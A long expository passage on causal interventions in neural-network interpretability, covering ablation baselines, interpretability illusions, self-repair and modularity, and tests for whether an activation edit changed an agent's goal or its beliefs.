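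Still, the stricter test should not be an absolute requirement. Interventions are useful because they separate things that normally go together, such as Cheryl's bananas and her potassium level. If the booking model's estimates of speed and price always rise and fall together, changing one alone must produce a state that no input produces. A researcher who refused to create such states could never tell the two estimates apart. The value of the evidence depends on whether later layers process the unusual state as they process normal ones.

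### Zero, mean and resampled values

A researcher who ablates a component has to replace its output with another value. The usual choices are zero, the component's average output over many inputs, and its output on another input picked at random. The last is called resampled ablation and is the same operation as patching.

Suppose two units, a and b, take only the values (8, 4) and (4, 8), each half the time. The table shows what happens when a researcher ablates unit a in the state (8, 4).

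| Replacement for a | New state | Distance from the nearest normal state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 4) | 5.7 |
| Mean | (6, 4) | 2 |
| Resampled | (8, 4) or (4, 4) | 0 or 4 |

Setting a to zero takes the network furthest from its normal range. Setting it to its mean of 6 keeps the network closer, although a is never 6. Resampling always gives a value that a sometimes has, but half the time that value doesn't fit b, and the network is then further from normal than with the mean. This ranking would be different for other components. In the small network, for example, h2 is 0 whenever x2 is at least as large as x1, so zero is a normal value for it.

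In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that resampling does not always keep activations within their normal range. For example, if the normal states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Every such patch stays within the normal range only if the coordinates can vary independently, so that any combination of their normal values is also a normal state. This is rarely true of units that respond to the same text.

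### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common edits move the activations of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One edit added the average difference between two conditions, another replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the third swapped a variable found by distributed alignment search. For each edit, the team compared the edited activations with the natural ones they should resemble, using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match the other set. For all three edits, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

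Grant and colleagues point out that this doesn't invalidate the methods, because some departures are harmless. If a later layer depends only on the sum of two units, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 doesn't affect that layer. More generally, a departure v makes no difference to a layer with weights W if Wv = 0, because W(h + v) = Wh for any activation h. A departure may also be harmless if later layers depend only on whether a value is positive and the edit doesn't change its sign.

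Whether a departure from normal activations is harmless depends on the claim being tested. Changing two units by equal amounts in opposite directions doesn't affect a test of a claim about their sum, but it would make a test of how much each unit contributes unreliable. Sometimes a departure is necessary, as when a researcher has to move activations along a direction to check that it has no effect on a layer's output.

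Grant and colleagues' example of a harmful departure is a network with three hidden units that answers "A" if any of them is active and "B" otherwise. On natural A inputs, the active unit is either the first or the second. The third is never active on natural inputs, so they call it a hidden pathway. They add the average difference between A and B activations to the activations from two B inputs, and both answers change to "A". In one case the first unit becomes active, as it does on some natural A inputs, but in the other only the third does. Both edits succeed if judged by the answers alone, but the one that works through the third unit doesn't show how the network normally recognises A.

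Grant and colleagues suggest checking such a result by moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. In their example this cancels the change of answer, which they take as confirmation that the departure from natural activations had caused it. But it also cancels the change that went through the first unit. Both edited activations end up halfway between the two natural A activations, where the network answers "B", so the check can't distinguish the two cases. The example also shows a risk of mean ablation, since the average of two A activations does not produce the answer "A".

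An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", to the network, which depends partly on a signal from the context. After the edit that activates the third unit, the network answers "A" when the signal is below 0.75 and "C" when it is higher. Without the edit, no signal below 1 would produce "C". Similarly, an edit to the booking model might seem to have no side effects on routine requests but change its answers to customers who mention a medical emergency. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every context.

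Their remedy is an extra penalty in the training of distributed alignment search. Suppose a swap should leave the model representing a fast route and a high price. The researchers collect natural activations from inputs with this combination, average them, and penalise edited activations that are far from the average:

total loss = ε × distance from the natural average + error in the predicted answers

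In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small ε reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On an artificial ten-class task, applying the penalty only to the relevant directions cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting recoding also worked better on classes outside its training set.

Grant and colleagues present this as a first step. The penalty discourages harmless and harmful departures alike, and it can't guarantee that no hidden pathway is involved. It also requires natural examples of the intended combination. If fast routes are always cheap in the available data, there are no examples of a fast, expensive route, which is when researchers most need an intervention to separate speed from cost.

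### How a patch can wake a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a very small example of a misleading patch. Their network copies its input to its output:

- h1 = x
- h2 = 0
- h3 = x
- y = 2·h2 + h3

The unit h3 carries the signal. The output does not depend on h1. It would change if h2 changed, but h2 is dormant because it is always 0. On the input 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Copying h3 from a run on the input 5 changes the hidden state to (1, 0, 5) and the output to 5.

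Suppose the researcher instead patches the direction halfway between h1 and h2. The position along this direction depends on h1 + h2, which is 1 in the original run and 5 in the other. The patch raises the sum by 4 and divides the increase equally, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as patching h3 would give. The difference in the sum came from h1, which cannot affect the output, but the patch moved half of it to h2, which can. In normal operation h1 and h2 have no effect on the output, but a researcher who saw this result might naturally conclude that together they carry the input.

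Neither patched state occurs naturally, since every input gives h1 = h3 and h2 = 0. The distance to the nearest natural state is about 2.8 for the correct patch and 2.4 for the misleading one. Choosing the patch that stays closer to a natural state would therefore mean choosing the misleading one.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the name-completion task. Earlier work had found that the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8, a block that processes each token position separately, contributes almost nothing to this task. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in this block that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching it reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7 per cent on average. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching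 the whole block increased the lead by 8 per cent. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

They contrast this with a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. Patching that direction cut the lead by 140.7 per cent, so on average the wrong name moved ahead. When the part that the relevant attention heads ignore was removed, patching still cut the lead by 127.5 per cent.

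Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the activations a network produces usually vary partly along directions that later weights ignore, and that this is simply a fact about its geometry. They also try removing the ignored part from h3, the unit that actually carries the signal in the toy network. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 per cent of the effect remains, so the removal test would wrongly reject h3.

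This calculation depends on whether the researcher rescales what is left of the direction to length 1. With rescaling, the patch gives 5 and h3 passes, but so does the misleading direction, because the same direction is left over in both cases. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, which is more than h3 keeps. Either way, Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails to pick out the misleading direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues say in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the two directions' roles. They add that in a real model the rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

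Wu and colleagues also object that the patch in the real MLP changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regard as finding nothing. They distrust the measure based on the lead because a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the lead without affecting the answer. Their concern about the measure is fair, but GPT-2's average lead on this task corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and cutting that lead by 46.7 per cent would reduce those odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a function, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself.

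A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, is weaker. They found directions that made GPT-2 XL get facts wrong, such as the location of a landmark, and the effect again disappeared when they removed the ignored part. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction probably wouldn't work for any other pair. More usefully, Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a common kind of weight edit. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

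The two teams disagree less about the MLP than their language suggests. Wu and colleagues conclude from the low score that the MLP holds hardly any information about the order of the names, and Makelov and colleagues also think that it doesn't normally pass this information on. There is no illusion if the claim is only that patching a direction can shift the output, but the results for the whole block and for random weights are strong evidence against the claim that the model normally uses that direction.

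### Right answers from the wrong mechanism

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful edits worked for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After each edit, they switched the pathways off to see whether the answer depended on them. The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, and "he" or "she" to match a noun such as "king".

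Distance from normal activations was a poor guide. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Wrong-mechanism successes were therefore usually closer to normal than genuine ones, as in the toy network. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

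Distributed alignment search was especially prone to find the planted pathways, because it optimizes for the right answer and uses whatever route is easiest. When the researchers trained it with pathways that pushed some later units outside their normal range, between 81 and 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mostly on those pathways. On the is/are task, the share ranged from under 1 per cent to 76 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5 per cent.

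Liu and Chen's own test forces each unit downstream of the edit back into the range it has on natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also accounts for combinations did better in most but not all cases.

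They then applied the test to unmodified models. At most 0.8 per cent of successful standard edits relied on later units being out of range. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 per cent of the successes on the is/are task looked suspicious when they barred the search from using the most obvious directions. The low figures are reassuring about hidden pathways that depend on out-of-range units. But the test caught at most 2.6 per cent of the planted cases in which only the combination was unnatural, so it would probably miss naturally occurring cases of that kind.

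### How widely an effect has to hold

An edit may work through the normal mechanism and still have a different effect on the next prompt. Suppose an output depends on an activation a as follows:

y = ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 1)

If a starts at 0, adding 1 raises y from 0 to 1. If a starts at 1, the same edit lowers y from 1 to 0. The size of the edit also matters, because adding 3 to a starting value of 0 lowers y to −1. The generalization that increasing a increases y therefore fails for some edits, even though the equation holds for all of them. Hooke's law, by contrast, itself fails when a spring is overstretched.

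To support that generalization for the booking model, the effect would have to hold on a representative sample of the requests it covers, including ones phrased differently from those used to find the edit. It would also have to hold in different contexts, such as after a long conversation or under other instructions from the travel company, and across a range of edit sizes. That range should match the changes real inputs produce if the claim is about normal operation, or include every strength the company intends to use if the claim is about control. A claim that the edit makes fast routes more likely requires only that the effect never reverses within the range, while a claim that it adds 10 percentage points requires roughly that increase throughout.

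An edit can raise a score on average while lowering it on some prompts. If it adds 10 points on four prompts in five and subtracts 20 on the fifth, the average is a gain of 4 points. Makelov and colleagues' results show how much an edit's effect can vary between prompts. Patching the residual-stream direction to which the relevant attention heads were most sensitive cut the correct name's lead by 111.5 per cent on average, enough to put the wrong name ahead, but the model changed its answer on only 45.1 per cent of prompts.

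Joshi and colleagues cite two similar failures from 2024. Tan and colleagues found that steering along a direction may not reliably change behaviour, even when a simple classifier can use that direction to detect the concept accurately. Miller and colleagues found that circuits can be brittle. For example, an ablation that suppresses a behaviour on the test set may not suppress it on other prompts. Edits don't always carry over to other models either. Liu and Chen report that edits at the subject's position often changed the pronoun in the Pythia models but rarely did in Qwen2.5-7B.

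Joshi and colleagues argue that such failures often come from answering a different question from the one in the claim. They want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which edits they allow, and which hypotheses their evidence cannot tell apart. They illustrate the last point with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, if every available change to a text alters both its sentiment and its topic, researchers can identify only the combination. More prompts of the same kind won't help. The booking researchers need requests for which the fastest route is not the cheapest.

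They also argue that claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a specified edit to an activation, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the edit. The argument is more convincing for claims about concepts, because nobody can rerun a prompt "with a different goal" until they know which edit changes only the goal.

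### Certifying an effect over a stated range

Once researchers have chosen the range, they still have to estimate the effect from a limited number of runs. Asiaee, whose method certified the name-completion circuits described earlier, requires them to state two distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. The result is then an average over both:

θ = average of score(input, intervention)

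The result can depend on which interventions are chosen. Asiaee compressed a hidden layer in a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of its 512 units. He then swapped the values of some of the remaining units between two images and checked whether the original and compressed networks still agreed. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the best compression method gave 99.0 per cent agreement, but the same method gave 68.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reported only the first would make the compression look much more faithful.

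The method also guards against some common ways of becoming overconfident. For a fixed number of runs n, and scores between 0 and 1, a simple bound gives a margin of error of ε with confidence 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence therefore takes 738 runs. This bound fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid at every check. They usually need more data, but one version narrows quickly when the scores vary little. In the compression example, that version needed 64 runs to certify at least 90 per cent agreement, while a cruder one needed 1,141.

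Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this but reweights the results. If one kind of intervention makes up 10 per cent of the stated distribution but 50 per cent of the runs, each of those runs gets a weight of 0.2. Anyone who tests many components and reports the best one also needs a stricter standard for each, since one may look good by chance.

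A certified average can still hide reversals. In the name-completion experiments, Asiaee's score runs from 0 for no recovery of the normal behaviour to 1 for full recovery, and he counts anything below 0 as 0. A patch that pushes the model the wrong way therefore gets the same score as one that does nothing. Researchers who care about reversals could instead score each run 1 if the effect has the intended direction and 0 if it doesn't. If they fix the number of runs at 299 in advance and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the edit fails on fewer than 1 per cent of cases in the stated distribution. This assurance doesn't extend to how the edited model plans deliveries if the distribution contains only flight bookings.

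## Whether self-repair breaks modularity

Ablating a component often changes a network's output by less than the component normally contributes, because other components partly compensate. This effect, called self-repair, looks like a failure of modularity, since removing one part seems to change how other parts work. If so, an ablation would not count as an intervention, because Woodward's 1997 conditions exclude any change to X that also alters how Y depends on its other causes.

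### Experiments on self-repair

The first known case came from GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three attention heads, which they called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences about three unrelated names, other heads, the "backup name movers", began to do the copying.

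Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, have since measured how much the backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. In the intact model, the right name's score exceeds the wrong one's by 2.57 on average, and removing all three name movers reduces this lead only to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight backup heads to the lead rises from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise matters, they removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the lead fell by a further 0.57.

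In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported self-repair between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using factual prompts, they measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that score when researchers ablate the layer, replacing its output, and let all later layers respond. McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer should also disrupt the later layers that use its output. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 increased the direct effect of those in layer 20. Dropout, a training method that switches off random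 parts of a network, might have explained the self-repair, but DeepMind had trained the model without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from narrow tasks to ordinary text. They replaced the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from unrelated passages, using a million tokens of text for Pythia-1B and similar tests on other models. Their measure was

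self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair. On average it restored only part of the loss, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes ablation raised the score.

Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so dividing by the new size scales up what remains. Suppose the right word's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the rest grows by 2 per cent. The new score is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30 per cent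 of a head's direct effect on average, but warn that this figure is imprecise.

They also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution and cancel less of it when the head is removed. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for self-repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens. Two heads in GPT-2 small play a similar role on the name-completion task by lowering the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair on that task to them.

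Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The team moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on a true statement to their values on a matching false one, or the other way round, and measured what later components contributed at each step. The results roughly followed a line:

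contribution = constant + slope × strength of the original signal

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so they supported the answer more, or opposed it less, as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation reveals a connection already active in the intact model rather than switching on a reserve.

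This fits the figures from GPT-2 small, where the backups were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers. But the main experiment used only one task, and its components were chosen because their weights relate to words about truth and falsity. On the name-completion task, seven of the ten heads that the edit could affect followed the line. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. This may be because removing a head shrinks the stream, while swapping a neuron's value need not. The evidence therefore supports a common pattern but not yet a single explanation for all self-repair.

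### A network with two components

Here is a small network that repairs itself:

- B = 0.7 × (1 − A)
- y = A + B

Normally A is 1, so B is 0 and y is 1. If a researcher ablates A by setting it to 0, B rises to 0.7 and y falls to 0.7, so the total effect is a loss of 0.3. If the researcher also holds B at 0, y falls to 0, so the direct effect is a loss of 1. The difference of 0.7 between the two effects is self-repair.

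The value of B changed, but its equation did not, and y is still the sum of A and B. The ablation replaced only the equation for A, so modularity holds. The change in B does not violate M2 or M4 either, because B lies on a path from A to y.

Self-repair can still violate faithfulness, the assumption that effects along different paths do not cancel out. Raising A by 1 raises y by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.7 through B. If it lowered y by 1 through B instead, the two effects would cancel, and y would be 1 whatever the value of A. A researcher who ablated A and measured only y would conclude that A did nothing, although A normally supplies the entire output.

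This problem remains even with the network's code, because the code shows only which units feed into which. Researchers rely on faithfulness when they ablate a component, see no effect on a behaviour, and take this as evidence that the component doesn't matter for that behaviour.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. In *Robustness and Modularity*, the philosopher Boone points out that such cancellation may be common in systems that keep some function stable. Results for language models give some support to each side. Repair is incomplete on average, so most important heads should still show some effect when ablated. Yet Rushing and Nanda found a head in Pythia-410M whose large direct effects had no clear relation to the changes in score after ablation, which suggests nearly complete repair.

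Boone notes that compensation also tends to have limits. Suppose B equals 1 − A but cannot exceed 0.5. Setting A to 0.6 leaves y at 1, while setting it to 0 lowers y to 0.5. Trying edits of several sizes can therefore reveal an effect that a small edit would miss. If B has no such limit, the researcher has to hold B fixed.

The backup is just as easy to overlook. Add a component C that is always 0, so that y = A + B + C. In the intact network B is also 0, so removing either B or C makes no difference. After the researcher ablates A, removing B lowers y by 0.7, while removing C has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that scores based on each component in the intact model cannot always tell a backup from an irrelevant component. They instead rank heads by how much more damage ablating them does after the name movers have been ablated. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above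 another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method they tested that used only the intact model.

### Normalisation and further training

Normalisation does not break modularity if the causal model includes the divisor as a variable, though it may seem a greater threat than a backup head because it changes the contribution of every component at once. The network computes the divisor from the stream by a fixed formula, and the ablated head is one of its causes. In the example with a score of 10, removing one head changed the divisor, which multiplied all the other contributions by 1.02, but all the equations stayed the same. If the researcher leaves the divisor out of the model, the equation for the output appears to change.

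Researchers can also block this path by holding the divisor at its original value. When Gong and colleagues did this, the backup heads' importance still grew about 80 per cent as much, so most of the backup behaviour on that task has another cause.

Further training is different because it changes the weights. Suppose developers ablate A and then train the small network until y is 1 again. Training might do this by adding a constant to one equation:

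B = 0.7 × (1 − A) + 0.3

With A at 0, B and y are now both 1. If the developers then set A back to 1, B is 0.3 and y is 1.3 instead of 1. Undoing the ablation no longer restores the original behaviour, because training has changed a mechanism. Ablation followed by training is therefore not an intervention on A alone, and a researcher who wants to know what A did should measure the effect before any further training. The self-repair in the experiments above did not come from training, because it appeared while the weights stayed the same.

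### The gene-knockout argument

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell argued in 2008 and 2009 that biological systems often fail to be modular. She drew on experiments in which biologists disable, or knock out, a gene in mice to learn what it does. According to Mitchell, up to 30 per cent of knockouts have little or no visible effect, though other estimates are 10 to 15 per cent. A duplicate gene may have done the missing gene's job, but this is a minor problem because researchers can knock out both copies. If the mouse is still normal without any copies, Mitchell suggests, the remaining genes may have begun to interact in new ways. In that case, intervening on one causal relationship has changed others. She concludes that such systems need new concepts of causation and new methods of studying it.

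Boone answers that a knockout may have an effect nobody has noticed. In one case, researchers disabled a hormone receptor in mice and found nothing wrong in a wide range of tests. They then made the mice swim as part of an unrelated experiment and saw that their coats took unusually long to dry, which led to the discovery of a gland disorder. A German clinic that examined more than 80 lines of knockout mice found previously unknown changes in 95 per cent of them. Boone thinks that assuming modularity encourages researchers to keep looking.

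Where compensation is real, Boone often attributes it to feedback. The main example is a 2005 study by Swensen and Bean of Purkinje cells, neurons that depend on a sodium current to fire in bursts. When the researchers reduced this current with a drug, the cells kept firing in bursts because the opposing potassium currents also fell, by about half. Cells from mice without the gene for one type of sodium channel also fired in bursts, but because they had a larger calcium conductance and a potassium current that responded less to calcium.

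The response to the drug is like B in the small network, since the potassium current changed but its influence on the cell's firing did not. The knockout is harder to reconcile with modularity. Boone argues that modularity survives because all the changes are effects of the knockout. But the relationship between calcium and potassium itself changed, and under the definition Boone quotes from Woodward, an intervention should be able to leave the other equations unchanged. Boone also suggests that a system may be modular only on some timescales, which seems a better answer. Interventionists don't have to claim that everything in biology is modular. Woodward gives modularity an important role in mechanistic explanation, but in *Mechanistic Explanation* he agrees with the philosopher John Dupré that this kind of explanation may not suit many biological systems.

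Mitchell's argument does not apply to ablations in a network with fixed weights. A knockout mouse has grown up without the gene before anyone examines it, whereas an ablated network produces its output in the same run as the ablation. Backup heads resemble duplicate genes, though they are less similar to each other than duplicate genes are, and no new interactions develop during the run. There is also no feedback within a single pass through the layers. When a model writes a long answer, it may correct an error that the ablation caused, but it uses the same equations at every step.

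The argument is more relevant to networks that are trained further after an edit. It may also apply to higher-level descriptions, because removing a model's goal could change the rule by which its beliefs affect its choices, even if the weights stay fixed.

### Null results and suspected goals

Suppose researchers suspect that a component in layer 12 of the flight-booking model carries the goal of saving customers money. They ablate it, and the model still books the cheapest flights. If a developer wanted to remove that behaviour, the ablation failed. The result also shows that the component's total effect on the tested bookings was too small to change them.

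The result does not show that the component plays no part in the model's normal choices. Later components may have compensated for its loss, or it may be a backup whose effect appears only when another component is missing. The cheapest flight's score may have fallen but stayed above the next one's, just as GPT-2 small's lead fell from 2.57 to 2.29. As with the mice, the ablation may also have changed something that nobody tested, such as how the model plans deliveries.

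To look for hidden compensation, the researchers can repeat the ablation while holding the normalisation and the later components at their original values. If the model now chooses other flights, the component has a direct effect on bookings. But this test can force the network into an unnatural state. In the small network, for example, A and B are never both 0 unless someone holds them there. If the bookings still don't change, the component probably has little direct effect on them, but it may act through the later components held fixed. To test that, the researchers must let some of those components respond while holding the others.

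Even strong evidence that this component is irrelevant would not show that the model lacks the goal, because the goal could depend on other components or on many at once. Compensation also does not show that the model is protecting a goal. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally, but became more cautious after finding that normalisation, which only rescales the stream, accounts for part of the self-repair.

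## What would show that an edit changed a goal

When the flight-booking model starts choosing the fastest route, either a new goal or a new belief about fares can explain the choice. To tell them apart, researchers first have to state what a goal does that a belief does not. This is easier with a simpler agent that stands in a corridor, with cheese to its left and a coin to its right, and walks to one of them.

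A higher-level model of this agent needs a goal variable, G, for the object it pursues, and a belief variable, B, for where it takes each object to be. One equation combines them:

direction = the side on which B places G

When G is "cheese" and B is "cheese left, coin right", the agent goes left. Changing G to "coin" makes it go right, but so does changing B to "cheese right, coin left", so we can't tell from the direction alone which variable changed.

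The two variables also have different causes. B depends on what the agent sees, so it should change when someone moves the objects, while G should stay the same. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that many philosophers tie the content of an internal state to its causes as well as its effects. By this standard, an activation that changes whenever the cheese moves is a poor candidate for the goal, however strongly it affects the direction.

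### The four conditions applied to a goal

Suppose a researcher edits the agent's activations to change G from "cheese" to "coin". For this to count as an intervention on G with respect to the direction, it has to meet Woodward's conditions:

- M1: The edit alone determines G. Instructions, or whatever else normally sets the goal, no longer have any influence on it.
- M2: The edit affects the direction only through G. It does not also alter B or push the agent to the right.
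- M3: Nothing that leads to the edit affects the direction by another route. A researcher who makes the edit only when the coin is on the right breaches this, because the layout also affects B.
- M4: The edit leaves unchanged every cause of the direction that does not lie on the path through G. Here that mainly means B.

The edit must also leave the rule that combines G and B unchanged. If the edited agent moved away from whatever G specified, the edit would have changed that rule.

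M4 allows some changes in belief. An agent that now wants the coin may look at it more closely and notice that it is chocolate wrapped in foil. This belief is an effect of the new goal, so it lies on the path from the edit through G. The edit is fat-handed only if it changes beliefs by some other route. Researchers can partly tell whether it did by measuring beliefs immediately after the edit, before the agent sees anything new.

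### Four explanations and two tests

Before the edit the agent goes left, and afterwards it goes right. At least four hypotheses fit:

- It now wants the coin.
- It still wants cheese but believes that the cheese is on the right, wherever the cheese really is.
- It still wants cheese but takes the coin for cheese, and no longer recognises the real cheese.
- Its goal and beliefs are the same as before, but it has a bias towards moving right.

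Only the hypothesis that the agent's goal is now the coin describes a change of goal. Two tests can distinguish this hypothesis from the others. The researcher can swap the objects, so that the coin is on the left, and watch where the agent goes. The researcher can then put the objects back and ask the agent where the cheese is.

| Hypothesis | Direction, original layout | Direction, objects swapped | Answer, original layout |
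|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin | Right | Left | Left |
| Believes the cheese is on the right | Right | Right | Right |
| Takes the coin for cheese | Right | Left | Right |
| Has a bias to the right | Right | Right | Left |

Swapping the objects shows whether the agent is following the coin or a side of the corridor. The answer to the question shows whether it knows where the cheese is. Neither test can distinguish the hypotheses alone, but each hypothesis predicts a different pair of results.

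Two tests with two outcomes each can separate at most four hypotheses, so any further hypothesis must predict the same results as one of these. For example, an agent that has come to dislike cheese would give the same results as one that wants the coin. Replacing the coin with a stone would help distinguish them, because the agent that dislikes cheese would still walk to the stone, while the agent that wants the coin would have no reason to. Similarly, an edit that reverses all the agent's beliefs about left and right would give the same results as one that makes it mistake the coin for cheese. The researcher could distinguish these by asking about a lamp on the left-hand wall.

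Real edits may also do several things at once. Suppose the agent computes a score for going right and goes right if the score is positive. Before the edit, the score is −2 in the original layout and 2 with the objects swapped. After the edit, the scores are 3 and −1. The edit has therefore added 5 in the original layout and subtracted 3 in the other. If it combines a pull towards the coin, c, with a constant push to the right, r, then

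r + c = 5
r − c = −3

so c is 4 and r is 1. Most of the effect follows the coin, but some of it is a bias. (The calculation assumes that the two effects add up and are equally strong in both layouts.) The pull towards the coin may still come from a new goal or from mistaking the coin for cheese, and the researcher needs the agent's answers to tell which.

### Whether answers and movements use the same belief

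The table relies on the assumption that the agent's answers and actions depend on the same belief variable. If they don't, a mistaken belief can look like a new goal. Suppose the agent keeps separate records of the room for answering questions and for walking, and the edit makes it mistake the coin for cheese only in the walking record. In the original layout, it goes right but correctly answers that the cheese is on the left. After the swap, it goes left. An agent that wants the coin would produce the same results, but this one still wants cheese.

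Psychologists who use questionnaires have a similar problem. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, proposes as a minimal condition for measurement that O is a valid measure of X only if X causally influences O. A thermometer meets this condition because changes in temperature cause changes in the reading. A strong correlation is not enough, because if O and X are correlated only through a shared cause, O stops tracking X as soon as something else changes X.

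Before the edit, the agent's answers and movements agree in every layout, but perhaps only because both depend on the same picture of the room. An edit later in the network can change the belief that guides the movements without changing the answers. Agreement in the unedited agent therefore doesn't support the assumption that the answers report that belief. Better evidence would come from taking the activations that carry the layout in a run with the objects swapped, and patching them into the unedited agent. If some patches change where the agent walks but not what it answers, it has at least two records of the layout.

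Psychological labels can also be ambiguous, as "total cholesterol" is. Eronen points out that patients who report "impaired concentration" may mean that their minds go blank, that unwanted thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off the topic. Eronen adds that statistical methods such as factor analysis are a poor guide to the underlying causes. The label "where the agent believes the cheese is" could also cover several different things.

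Researchers can rely less on the agent's answers by giving it other tasks. An agent can use the same belief to pursue many goals, so one that mistakes the coin for cheese should make that mistake in other tasks. If someone asks it to put the food in the fridge, it should put the coin there. An agent that wants the coin and knows it isn't cheese should put the cheese there, provided it cooperates. This test still assumes that the agent uses the same belief in both tasks, but that may be more plausible for two fetching tasks than for fetching and answering questions.

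### Standing goals and represented instructions

An agent may also pursue something because of an instruction. Suppose someone tells it to fetch the cheese, and it stores the instruction as it walks. An edit that changes the stored instruction to "fetch the coin" sends it to the coin in every layout, though it can still say where the cheese is. But the agent's standing goal may be to do as people ask. If so, the edit has changed something more like a belief about what people asked for, and the standing goal is the same as before.

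The usual test is to give the agent a new instruction after the edit, such as "fetch the cheese". If the edit changed only the stored instruction, the new one should replace it, and the agent should go to the cheese. If the agent has acquired a standing goal of getting coins, it may go to the coin anyway.

The agent's persistence would be more informative if the researcher made the edit once and then stopped. If the researcher overwrites the stored instruction at every step, no new instruction can take effect, so the agent will fetch the coin whatever anyone tells it. M1 requires this of an intervention, so the persistence shows only that the researcher is still intervening.

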